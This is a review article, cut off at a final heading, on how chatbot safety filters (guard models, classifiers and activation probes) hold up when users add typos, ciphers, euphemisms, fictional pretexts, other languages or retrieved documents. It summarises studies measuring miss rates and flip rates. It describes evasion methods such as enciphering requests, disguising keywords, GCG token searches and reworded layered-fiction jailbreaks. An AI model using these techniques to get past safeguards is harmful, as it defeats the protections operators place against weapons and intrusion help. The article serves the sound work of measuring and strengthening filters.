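# Adversarial robustness of chatbot safety filters under user-supplied content and multi-turn conversations

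## What a chatbot safety filter is and how it decides

A chatbot safety filter is software, separate from the chatbot's language model, that decides whether a message or an answer may pass. Companies that run chatbots use filters to check users' messages, the model's answers, or both, to keep people from getting help with things like weapons or breaking into computers. Most filters are now machine-learning models themselves, and they let some harmful material through and block some harmless material. Research on their adversarial robustness examines how much worse these errors get when the input changes in ways that should not affect the filter's decision. A person may make such changes to get past the filter, or real messages may be longer and messier than the ones the developers trained it on.

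Developers also train the chatbot's model to refuse harmful requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind give the usual reason for having a separate filter as well, which is that current training methods do not make refusals robust enough to rely on alone.

### The path of one message

Before a safety filter classifies a user's question and any attached file, the system splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It may also translate or shorten the text. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper that compares several filters, tests one called X-Guard, which classifies an English translation produced by another model. The researchers cut the incoming text at 512 tokens and capped the translation at 256, which is perhaps 200 words, so anything past these limits had no influence on X-Guard's verdict.

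The prepared text goes to the input filter, which gives it a score or a grade for harm. If the result reaches a set threshold, the turn ends and the user sees a block message. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested such a pipeline at Microsoft in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*. They used Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's commercial moderation service, which grades a text as Safe, Low, Medium or High in each harm category, and their system blocked at Medium or above. Attachments can go through the same check as typed text. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* lists uploads, prompts and answers as material that the company's automated tools examine.

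A message that passes the filter goes to the chatbot's model, which may answer or decline. The model declines by generating a refusal the same way it generates any other text, without a separate verdict. Training has made a refusal the likely output for certain requests.

The output filter then examines the answer. It may wait for the complete text, which delays what the user sees, or check the text as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that scores the answer in batches of tokens while the model is generating it.

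Account-level action is slower. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, it ranges from warnings to account termination, depends partly on past violations, and can be appealed. Trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. These account assessments can also affect the other layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. The same request can therefore get different treatment depending on who sends it, so an outside tester with a new account observes only one of the possible settings.

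### Why the filter and the refusal need separate measurement

A user who receives "I can't help with that" often cannot tell whether a filter or the model's own training caused the refusal. Testers who send harmful requests to a finished product and count the harmful answers have the same problem, because they are measuring the filters and the model's trained refusals together.

Developers can test a model's own refusals separately from the filters, because they can switch the filters off. The results for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a system's safeguards) in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from attacks on the model without the production safeguards. The card notes that they measure "only one layer" of the defence. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new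 training techniques for the model, so neither set of results is evidence about a filter.

Anthropic's published tests mostly attack the whole system rather than the filter alone. Cunningham and colleagues compared an older filter design with a newer one, but the older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one Claude Opus 4. They argue that the difference in models hardly affects the comparison, because earlier Anthropic work found that the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the filter. That may well be right for these filters, which specialise in a narrow set of weapons topics, but it is less obviously right in general. Hu and colleagues found that filtering only the answers left users with more useful responses than filtering the inputs. They attribute this partly to the model, which safely handled many messages that an input filter would have blocked. A system with a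 mediocre filter can therefore look very good if its model is cautious.

### The main kinds of filter

The simplest filters are keyword lists, which block any text that contains a listed word or phrase. OpenAI still names blocklists among its tools, along with hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Keyword lists take almost no computing power and behave predictably, but they match words regardless of meaning, so a list that includes "kill" blocks a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

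Small classifiers learn from examples instead. Developers label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a policy, then train a model to reproduce the labels. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) notes that the classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from the labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025), older services of this type, such as OpenAI's moderation API and Google's Perspective API, were not designed for long, complicated chatbot conversations.

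Newer small classifiers have closed some of that gap. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters. It takes the category names and definitions as input along with the text. In one pass, it gives verdicts on the prompt and the response and labels for 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies. In the developers' own tests on nine public benchmarks, its accuracy was competitive with that of filters 23 to 90 times its size, and its latency was up to 17 times lower.

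Guard models are full language models that developers have trained or prompted to act as filters. Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, set the pattern for later ones. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built the original by further training Llama-2-7B and moved to Llama-3.1-8B for the third generation, while WildGuard, from 2024, started from a Mistral model and added a check on whether the chatbot had refused. More recent guard models are designed for particular platforms. Roblox Guard 1.0, which Nandwana and colleagues trained on over 384,000 examples for the gaming company Roblox, has a taxonomy of 25 categories, including spam and attempts to lead users off the platform.

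Probes take a different input altogether. While the chatbot's model processes a message, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers in place of the text. It counts as a filter because it is a separate component with its own verdict, even though it depends on the model's internals. In the simplest version, the linear probe, the score for a message of *n* tokens is

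score = σ( (1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ + b )

where xⱼ holds the activations for token *j*, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The system acts if the score exceeds the threshold τ.

Probes are attractive because they add almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same classification, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's 2026 system uses a linear probe to screen all traffic. Businesses that rent a chatbot through an interface normally can't access its activations, so probes remain a tool for the companies that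 run the models.

### From written policy to verdict

A guard model gets its instructions through a prompt template, a fixed text with slots for the parts that vary. The template in *GSPR* (2025) is fairly typical. It contains, in order, an instruction to act as a policy expert, a block of harm categories, the conversation between two markers, and the required output format, which is step-by-step reasoning, the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the single most relevant category. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 22 risk categories plus "safe", each with a short code, and its larger version has an extra slot where an operator can redefine categories in ordinary language. Its text slot accepts a prompt, a response, or both. The choice matters because an answer can look harmless without its question.

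OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters, go furthest in this direction. The developer supplies the whole policy with each piece of content, and the model produces its reasoning and a conclusion. A video game forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it the same day. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. Internally, the company first runs small, fast classifiers to choose which content to send to the slower reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches.

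A verdict of "unsafe" is usually based on a number or can be replaced by one. An operator can use the probability that the guard model assigned to the word "unsafe" as a score. Other guards output a number directly. JailJudge, another filter in the *CourtGuard* comparison, rates a prompt and its answer together from 1 to 10, and any rating above 2 counts as a successful jailbreak. Such a low cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms.

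The operator chooses the filter's threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless messages. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the filter would block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of missed harm and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. Comparing how much harm two filters catch is of little use unless their false-alarm rates are similar.

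### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a filter has a miss rate, which is the share of harmful items it lets through, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless items it blocks. Because the two rates have different denominators, a filter with a low false-positive rate can still block more harmless items than harmful ones when harmful items are rare.

Take 10,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful, and a filter that catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 1%.

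| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All messages | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Of the 189 blocks, 90 are correct, or 48%. This share is the filter's precision. It equals pc / (pc + (1 − p)f), where *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful messages the filter catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages it blocks. If harmful messages were ten times rarer, the same filter's precision would drop to about 8%. If 1% of messages were still harmful but the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, precision would rise to about 90%.

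Benchmark scores tend to hide this, because test sets contain far more harmful items than real traffic does. The usual summary score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful items caught. Nandwana and colleagues used GPT-4o as a reference for labelling data and found that, measured against human experts, it caught 90.36% of violations with a false-positive rate of 9.34% and an F1 of 85.61%. Those figures imply that its precision was about 81% and that roughly three in ten test items were violations. On the 10,000 messages above, the same rates would produce about 925 wrong blocks and 90 right ones. Roblox never proposed to filter live traffic this way, but a filter can evidently have an F1 in the eighties and still make too many wrong blocks for any company to deploy it. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model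 of 82.9% on OpenAI's own moderation test set and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of real user queries.

Figures from live traffic are rarer and in some ways more useful. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently on production traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged can't be higher than that. It doesn't measure how much harmful traffic the system missed.

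Testers must attack a safety filter to learn what it misses under deliberate pressure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the tester obtains the prohibited result, so any reported rate should state its unit. If a tester makes ten attempts on each of ten test cases and succeeds only once on each of five cases, the rate is 5% per attempt and 50% per test case. The attack success rate also differs from the miss rate, because an attack on a complete assistant works only if the message passes the input filter, the model complies, and the answer passes the output filter. Cunningham and colleagues counted by query and found 13 serious breaches in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one. The newer design's rate is about half the older one's, though two breaches are too few for a reliable ratio.

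### What robustness means

A filter is robust if its verdict depends on the safety of the content and stays the same when only the form or surroundings change. Suppose f(x) is the verdict on a message x, and t is a change that doesn't affect the safety of x, such as a spelling error or an unrelated document pasted alongside. The filter is robust to t if f(t(x)) = f(x). Researchers often report the flip rate, which is the share of items whose verdict changes under t.

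A filter that blocks everything is perfectly stable, so stability is worthless without accuracy. It is harder to decide which changes leave safety unaffected. Nandwana and colleagues observe that content about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for children. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger, but the whole conversation can. In cases like these, a good filter should change its verdict with the context, and a test should not count that change as a failure.

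It also matters whether the changes come from a deliberate attacker, who watches what gets blocked, tries again, and needs to succeed only once. The average error rate matters little to such an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of Astra reflect this by giving the model credit only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

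Ordinary users don't try to evade the filter, but they misspell words, switch languages partway through and paste in far more text than they need to. The filter's error rate on realistic traffic is what matters for them. Since nearly all of them mean no harm, most of the errors they encounter are wrongful blocks. The filter can also fail them by missing a message it should catch, such as one written without punctuation by someone in distress.

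Kramár and colleagues put long samples of random traffic and harmless look-alikes in some test sets, and jailbreaks and automated attacks in others. Probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, but redesigning them to use the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all tokens helped considerably. Their techniques made no significant difference against attackers who adapt. Stronger defences also burden legitimate users. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

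## How changed spelling, wording and language alter the verdict

A person can write the same request with spelling mistakes, in euphemisms, as part of a story or in another language. The chatbot can usually still interpret it correctly, but the safety filter may not. A harmful request is dangerous when only the chatbot can interpret it. If neither can, the filter lets the message through and the user gets a useless answer.

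### Why a filter and a chatbot read the same text differently

The differences begin with tokenisation. A tokeniser typically has a single token for a common word but splits a misspelling of it into several rarer fragments. A filter with its own tokeniser may split the text at different points from the chatbot, so the same typo can affect one much more than the other. Some systems also normalise the text before filtering it, for instance by turning look-alike symbols into ordinary letters, so the filter classifies a slightly different text from the one the chatbot answers.

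Training coverage probably matters more. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, point out that most available guard models were trained on datasets derived from a single collection of conversations, which are unlikely to have included text in cipher. General-purpose language models are trained on far more varied text and can often decode ciphers.

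A filter's size also affects its verdict. Companies prefer small filters because they have to run on every message, but a small model may recognise harmful vocabulary and still misunderstand an indirect request.

### Typos and disguised words

Bassani and Sanchez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 15 filters. Thirteen were guard models, including six versions of Llama Guard, four of IBM's Granite Guardian and two of Google's ShieldGemma, and the other two were the general-purpose model Mistral 7B with different moderation prompts. They took 100 plainly harmful English prompts and 100 harmless ones, then put one typo in each keyword, disguised the keywords with symbols, gaps or rearranged letters, or converted the text into a simple cipher. They also rewrote the harmful prompts by hand in veiled language.

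The table averages their results over the 15 filters. The last column shows the average if an attacker could pick the most effective variant for each request.

| Change to the harmful request | Mean miss rate, by variant | Mean miss rate, best variant for each request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | – |
| One typo per keyword | 11–20% | 31% |
| Disguised keywords | 13–28% | 42% |
| Veiled wording | 30% | – |
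| Cipher | 52–82% | 92% |

Ciphers caused the most failures. Most filters passed nearly all enciphered text, and the few that blocked it mostly blocked harmless enciphered requests too, so they were detecting the cipher rather than the harm. Typos are more worrying in everyday use because people make them constantly. The most effective typos raised the miss rate of Llama Guard 3 8B from 1% to 20%. That model accounted for more than half of all guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2025.

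The Granite Guardian models had miss rates of 5% or less whatever the typo, but apparently because they had learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm. They also blocked between 7% and 62% of the harmless requests that contained typos, compared with 1–3% of the same requests without them. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking symbols, the models blocked over 90% of the harmless requests. A test with only harmful prompts would make these models look robust because it would not measure how often they block harmless requests, which would frustrate users who make typos.

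The researchers also tried a much stronger attack called GCG, which uses a filter's internal calculations to search for a string of tokens that makes it misclassify a request. Adding one token got harmful requests past the filters 44.5% of the time on average, and adding four did so about 96% of the time. An attacker needs the filter's weights to run this search directly, so the result applies most clearly to guard models that anyone can download.

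These figures come from models with at most about 9 billion parameters, and the study did not include any commercial moderation service. The harmful prompts were blatant, so failing to catch them shows a real weakness, but a filter that caught them might still miss subtler requests.

The obvious defence against altered characters is to undo the changes before the filter classifies the text. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that such cleaning might help with typos, though they didn't test it. The errors that cleaning introduces depend on who uses the chatbot. A spelling corrector will wrongly change surnames, slang and drug names. Replacing Cyrillic letters with identical-looking Latin ones, such as а with a, restores disguised English words but corrupts Russian text. Removing accents merges different words in Vietnamese, and removing invisible characters damages Persian, which uses one of them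 inside words. A system can avoid some of this by scoring both the original and the cleaned text and acting on the higher score, but this doubles the classification work and produces false alarms from both versions.

The other defence, which predates guard models, is to train the filter on altered text. In *Camouflage Is All You Need*, Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2024) disguised words in test sets for offensive language and misinformation, and their classifiers' performance fell by 14–26%. Training on disguised text reduced the drop to 2–7%. Granite Guardian's false alarms suggest that, for this to work well, the altered training text must include plenty of harmless examples.

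### How ordinary typos mislead a probe

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that typos can also mislead probes. Probes ought to be less exposed to these problems because they use the chatbot's own activations, rather than a second tokeniser or smaller language model. The researchers, at the security company Zenity, trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message, using 168,440 texts from 29 datasets. They then made about three small errors in each test message, mostly near the end, such as a mistyped letter or a missing full stop.

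At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious messages, down from 97.4%. Its miss rate rose more than fivefold, from 2.6% to 14.6%. AUROC, the probability that a filter scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, hardly changed, falling from 0.998 to 0.993, so anyone who looked only at AUROC would have missed the problem.

A typo can change a linear probe's verdict because it rotates the vector formed by the activations at the mistyped token. The rotation averaged 43° to 56°, while the vector's length stayed almost the same. By comparison, the vectors at the ends of two unrelated prompts differed by about 35°. Since the probe multiplies the activations by fixed weights, a rotation this large can push the score across the threshold. About ten tokens later, the effect falls to less than 15% of its original size. A typo early in a long message therefore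 hardly affects a probe that reads only the last token, but a typo in the final word can affect it a great deal.

The chatbot can still interpret the altered prompt because it uses the whole message. The researchers used another language model as a judge and found that three chatbots interpreted the altered prompt as the same request in 94.6% of cases.

David and colleagues then compared five probe designs on the short list of errors described above and on a harsher test with a typo in every second word. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of malicious messages caught, again at a 1% false-positive rate.

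| What the probe uses | A few errors, mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Weighted average of all tokens, with learned weights | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Pooling, which combines the evidence from many tokens, almost removes the harm from a few errors. A plain average fails when half the words are wrong, because it gives damaged tokens as much weight as intact ones. Learning the weights or selecting the highest-scoring tokens works better. Kramár and colleagues had already found that using the highest-scoring tokens helps probes with long texts, so this design helps with both errors and length. However, the company has to replace its existing probe to use it.

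Companies that want to keep a last-token probe have two options. The first is to train it on texts with random errors, which raised the share of malicious messages caught from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering 8.4 of the 12 lost points, with no loss on clean text. The test errors were of the same general kinds as the training errors, so the recovery may be smaller for unanticipated ones. The second option, which worked better, is to add a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, have the probe read the end of it, and discard the passage before the chatbot answers. Most of a typo's effect has faded by the end of the passage, and the probe caught 98.7% of malicious messages with errors and 99.3% of those without. Processing the passage took under 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for 32 requests processed together.

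The probe results come from a single chatbot model and don't show how much of the drop in performance comes from the typo's effect on activations and how much from words splitting into different tokens. A more serious limit is that unfamiliar sources of text reduced the probe's performance far more than typos did. When the researchers held back one dataset at a time and tested the probe on it, the last-token probe caught an average of only 38.9% of malicious messages on the seven datasets with both harmful and harmless texts, even without any added typos.

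### Euphemism and rewording

Text cleaning can't undo a euphemism, because every word in it is correctly spelled. In Bassani and Sanchez's test, filters missed an average of 30% of harmful requests in veiled language, and Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32%. The Granite Guardian models missed only 3–9%, but the researchers didn't test harmless requests in veiled language, so it isn't clear whether these models detected the harmful meaning or just flagged the veiled style.

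Training filters on euphemisms is the natural remedy, and it mainly requires human labour. Bassani and Sanchez wrote their veiled prompts by hand because the automatic methods they considered often changed the meaning of the request. A prompt whose meaning has changed may no longer be harmful, so its label could be wrong.

Plainer rewording is easier to automate. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model paraphrase chatbots' answers and then scored the paraphrases with six guard models, so their results concern output filters. They counted an answer as flipped if at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. Among answers that a guard model had confidently scored as unsafe, 36–75% flipped, compared with fewer than 1% of those it had confidently scored as safe. The 36–75% range probably overstates the problem, since one bad paraphrase is enough to count as a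 flip, and round values such as 50% and 75% suggest that the group contained very few answers. Still, some inconsistencies are hard to excuse. One guard model gave a polite refusal a safety score of 0.98 but scored a differently worded refusal at 0.41, which classed it as unsafe.

The researchers, at Qualcomm, then trained each guard model to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. When they used the average as the common score, the models drifted towards calling everything safe, which made them stable but less accurate. A more cautious target, which leans towards the unsafe end when only a few paraphrases look very safe, reduced the flip rate by 45% to 81%. Accuracy on a separate benchmark improved for five of the six models and was almost unchanged for the sixth. The method needs no new labels, but the gains don't carry over completely to unfamiliar styles. When the researchers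 rewrote answers in styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk, confidently safe answers flipped more often after the training than before it, in Llama Guard 3 (10.0% against 6.5%) and Granite Guardian (26.9% against 18.9%).

### Fictional and professional pretexts

A pretext changes the situation around a request but leaves the request itself intact. For example, the user may claim to be writing a film or to need the information for work. Bassani and Sanchez tested 84 jailbreak templates from public collections, many of which ask the chatbot to play a role. The average template had little effect, but for nine of the 15 filters, every harmful request got through with at least one of the templates. The other six resisted better, but they also blocked 22–89% of harmless requests inside the same templates. Some of that blocking may be reasonable, because a message that tells a chatbot to ignore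 its rules is itself a warning sign.

One test used a published attack that places the request inside layers of fiction, with five different scenes. With the most effective scene for each request, the mean miss rate was 39%, and the Granite Guardian models missed almost nothing. Rewording the attack while keeping its logic raised the mean miss rate to 82%, and one Granite Guardian model went from missing none of the requests to missing 98% of them. Three of the four Granite models had also blocked at least 92% of harmless requests placed in the original scenes. Most likely, these filters had seen the published attack, or something close to it, during training and had learned its wording. A good result on a well-known attack is therefore weak evidence that a filter will catch a new version of it.

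Professional pretexts pose a different problem because the claim may be true. A question about lethal doses can come from a nurse, and the filter can't check. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on two small guard models from Astroware AI, describes training that addresses part of this problem. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmful prompts and harmless counterparts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. The filter can't tell the two apart by keywords, so it has to learn from the rest of the sentence. In the developers' own tests on seven benchmarks, the smaller model had an average miss rate of 9.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.3%.

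Because the harmless counterparts have educational, journalistic, defensive or clinical framings, a filter trained on them could learn to treat those framings as evidence that a prompt is harmless. Someone could then use a false pretext to get a harmful request past it. The training data also includes harmful prompts in adversarial wrappers, which should reduce this risk. But the averages over seven general benchmarks don't isolate professional pretexts, so they don't show by how much.

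### Translation, other scripts and mixed languages

Many people write their language in more than one script. Bangla speakers, for example, often type it in Latin letters or mix it with English, and a filter may work only on the standard form. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) presents each prompt in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and in Bangla with some words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu words. Each prompt keeps its label in all three forms, so any difference in the miss rate comes from the form. The table shows the miss rates on 1,351 unsafe prompts.

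| Filter | Bangla script | Mixed languages | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57% | 60% | 52% |
| PolyGuard | 33% | 35% | 60% |
| IndicGuard | 30% | 32% | 63% |
| Mean of six general-purpose models prompted to classify | 47% | 49% | 63% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard miss roughly twice as many unsafe prompts when the prompts are written in Latin letters. Both are multilingual guard models, and *IndicGuard* (2026) describes training data in ten Indic languages, including Bengali (also called Bangla). Evidently a filter can cover a language in one script but not in another. Llama Guard 3 has no such gap, but only because it misses over half of the prompts in any form. About a quarter of the unsafe prompts are offensive remarks that don't ask for harmful help. Some guard models may allow those by design, so comparisons across a row are more reliable than the absolute figures.

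An unsafe prompt that a model labels safe doesn't always get a harmful answer from it. Command A+, one of the six general-purpose models, labelled 88% of the unsafe prompts in Latin letters as safe, but when the researchers had it answer prompts as a chatbot, it rarely complied with harmful ones in Latin letters. It also did badly on merely offensive messages, which called for a useful reply, and the researchers conclude that it didn't understand the text.

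Kabir and colleagues trained their own classifier on all three forms, and it missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in each. This supports training on the forms people actually use, but the size of the gain is doubtful because 576 of the 698 harmless test prompts are product complaints that a program turned into customer-support requests from templates. A classifier could do very well by learning to recognise those templates and calling almost everything else unsafe.

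Mixing languages had a small effect in the Bangla test. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of prompts for image generators, ShieldGemma flagged some prompts as unsafe in English translation, but rated more than a fifth of these as safe in their original mixed-language form. That fifth was only 2.13% of all the prompts in the study, because ShieldGemma rated over 90% of them as safe in either form.

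A filter's size affects which type of error grows when a request is translated. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), of the company Kontext, tested 19 filters that check the actions of AI agents, systems that use software tools on a user's behalf. They translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, leaving the proposed action unchanged. To account for random variation, they also measured how often a meaningless change in spacing changed the verdict, and subtracted that rate from the rate for translation. Among the nine filters with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the difference ranged from 1.5 percentage points for French to 4.4 for Amharic.

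Some of the smallest filters missed more attacks. One with 9 billion parameters caught 7.4 points fewer when the request was in Amharic. Filters with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless actions, by up to 5 points. Results for the largest commercial models changed by about one point at most. The most stable of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so its stability doesn't show that it reads Amharic well. English rewordings changed the verdicts less than translation did. The harmful part in this test was the action, which was not reworded, so this result is consistent with the results on euphemism.

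The chatbots themselves are no longer consistently less safe in low-resource languages, those with little training text. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an earlier multilingual jailbreak test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages was within one percentage point of the rate in high-resource ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Both studies measured models' answers, not separate filters. If small filters have improved less, a filter placed in front of a leading model may now be the weaker of the two outside English.

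One remedy is to translate every message into English before classifying it, as X-Guard does, but this adds delay, and the filter inherits the translator's mistakes and length limits. Another is to train on more languages. In *CREST* (2025), the developers group 100 languages by similarity and train on 13 well-resourced ones from across the groups, in the hope that the rest will benefit. Performance in the other 87 therefore depends on transfer from related languages. A useful precaution in any such training is to spread the languages evenly over harmful and harmless examples, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does with 46 languages, because a filter that is shown a language mostly in attacks may learn to block the people who speak it.

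## How documents and other user-supplied content alter the verdict

Chatbots accept uploaded files, pasted posts, retrieved web pages, images and descriptions of characters for the chatbot to play, and this material creates three problems for safety filters. First, adding harmless material can change the verdict on a request even when the request's wording and meaning stay the same. Second, a user may include harmful material for a good reason, such as pasting in a threatening message to ask whether to go to the police. Third, the material can contain instructions that the chatbot might follow, even though the user never wrote or noticed them.

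### How the material reaches the filter

Many applications combine the supplied material and the user's request into one string of text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. A typical template starts with an instruction to use the documents, then lists them, and ends with the question. If the application sends this string to a guard model as the user's message, the guard model may have to classify several pages of text when the user typed only one line.

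The string may have labels such as "Documents" and "Question", but a document could contain the same words. Pasted text often has no label at all. Someone who copies a forum post into the chat box and types a question under it knows where the post ends, but the filter has to infer it. Microsoft advises developers against putting their own instructions in the user's message, because filters often have difficulty distinguishing those instructions from the user's text.

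### Harmless passages that change the verdict

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured how often harmless passages change a guard model's verdict. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and prompted OpenAI's general-purpose open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B to act as filters. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and used keyword search to find the five Wikipedia passages that best matched each query. Each guard model classified every query twice, once alone and once with its passages.

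For the output test, eight chatbots answered the queries with the passages in their prompts, producing 54,179 answers. The guard models classified each answer twice, first with the query alone and then with the query and its passages, so only the passages differed.

For an input filter, the formula for the flip rate is:

flip rate = |{x : g(x) ≠ g(x′)}| / N

Here g(x) is the verdict on query x alone, x′ is the same query with the passages, and N is the number of queries. For an output filter, the comparison is between g(x, y) and g(x′, y), where y is the answer.

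| | Input filters | Output filters |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range over the five guard models | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

Researchers can compute a flip rate without knowing which verdicts are correct, which makes it cheap to measure on large datasets. For the same reason, it doesn't measure accuracy. A flip can correct a mistake as well as cause one, so the effect on the miss rate depends on the balance between the two. If every query in the test is harmful, *F* is the flip rate and *q* is the share of flips from right to wrong, then

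change in miss rate = F·q − F·(1 − q) = F(2q − 1)

Llama Guard 4 was the least robust input filter. The passages changed its verdict on about 24% of the queries, or about 1,630, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong. This produced roughly 1,470 new misses and 160 corrections, so about 1,300 more harmful queries got through and the miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points. The average rise across the five guard models was 7.3 points, and Llama Guard 4 accounts for about half of the combined increase.

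A filter that starts out mostly right has more right verdicts to lose, so even random flips would mostly be for the worse. A high share of flips from right to wrong therefore doesn't by itself show that the passages push verdicts in one direction. Better evidence comes from running the same input test on 1,569 harmless queries. About 14% of those verdicts flipped, but only a third of the flips were for the worse. The rest went from unsafe to safe, which lowered the false-positive rate. Harmless passages apparently make the whole message look safer, which makes verdicts more accurate for harmless queries but less accurate for harmful ones. She et al. suggest that guard models may associate informational text with safety, or default to "safe" when a complicated message leaves them uncertain.

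The 64% for output filters is less certain because it comes from 150 flips that the researchers labelled by hand, 30 for each guard model. For Llama Guard 3, only a third of the flips were for the worse, so adding passages corrected its verdict more often than it introduced a mistake. The mistakes also went in both directions. When the researchers added 50 flips from harmless queries, 127 of the 200 were for the worse, but only 107 went from unsafe to safe, so at least 20 of the new mistakes must have been false alarms.

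A guard model's robustness on inputs was a poor guide to its robustness on outputs. Llama Guard 4 was the least robust of the Llama Guard models on inputs but the most robust on outputs, while gpt-oss-20B ranked second of the five models on inputs and last on outputs. An operator who uses the same guard model to check both needs to test it on both.

#### The number and relevance of the passages

Adding just one passage was enough to cause most of the verdict flips. Going from one passage to ten raised flip rates only modestly for most guard models, but it changed the kind of flip. For Llama Guard 4 as an input filter, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Measuring only the flip rate would miss most of this deterioration.

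The relevance of the passages also had a modest effect. When the researchers replaced the matching passages with random ones from Wikipedia, input flip rates fell for three guard models and rose for the other two, including Llama Guard 4. Output flip rates fell by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for every guard model except gpt-oss-120B. Switching to a search program that matches passages by meaning rather than keywords reduced most flip rates but left the general pattern the same.

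Random passages also change verdicts, so some of the changes may reflect a general instability under almost any alteration. Demirkiran and Ernstberger corrected for this in their translation test. She et al. did not, so their figures may overstate how much of the problem is specific to documents.

#### Two remedies that helped little

The researchers first tried giving the guard model more time to reason. This cut gpt-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs, but its miss rate was still higher with passages than without them. The smaller gpt-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

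They also rewrote the guard model's prompt to tell it to ignore any retrieved documents in the message. This reduced the flip rate for three of the five input filters and all five output filters. But for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong. Telling a guard model to ignore the documents evidently doesn't stop them from affecting its verdict.

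### Harmful passages inside long files

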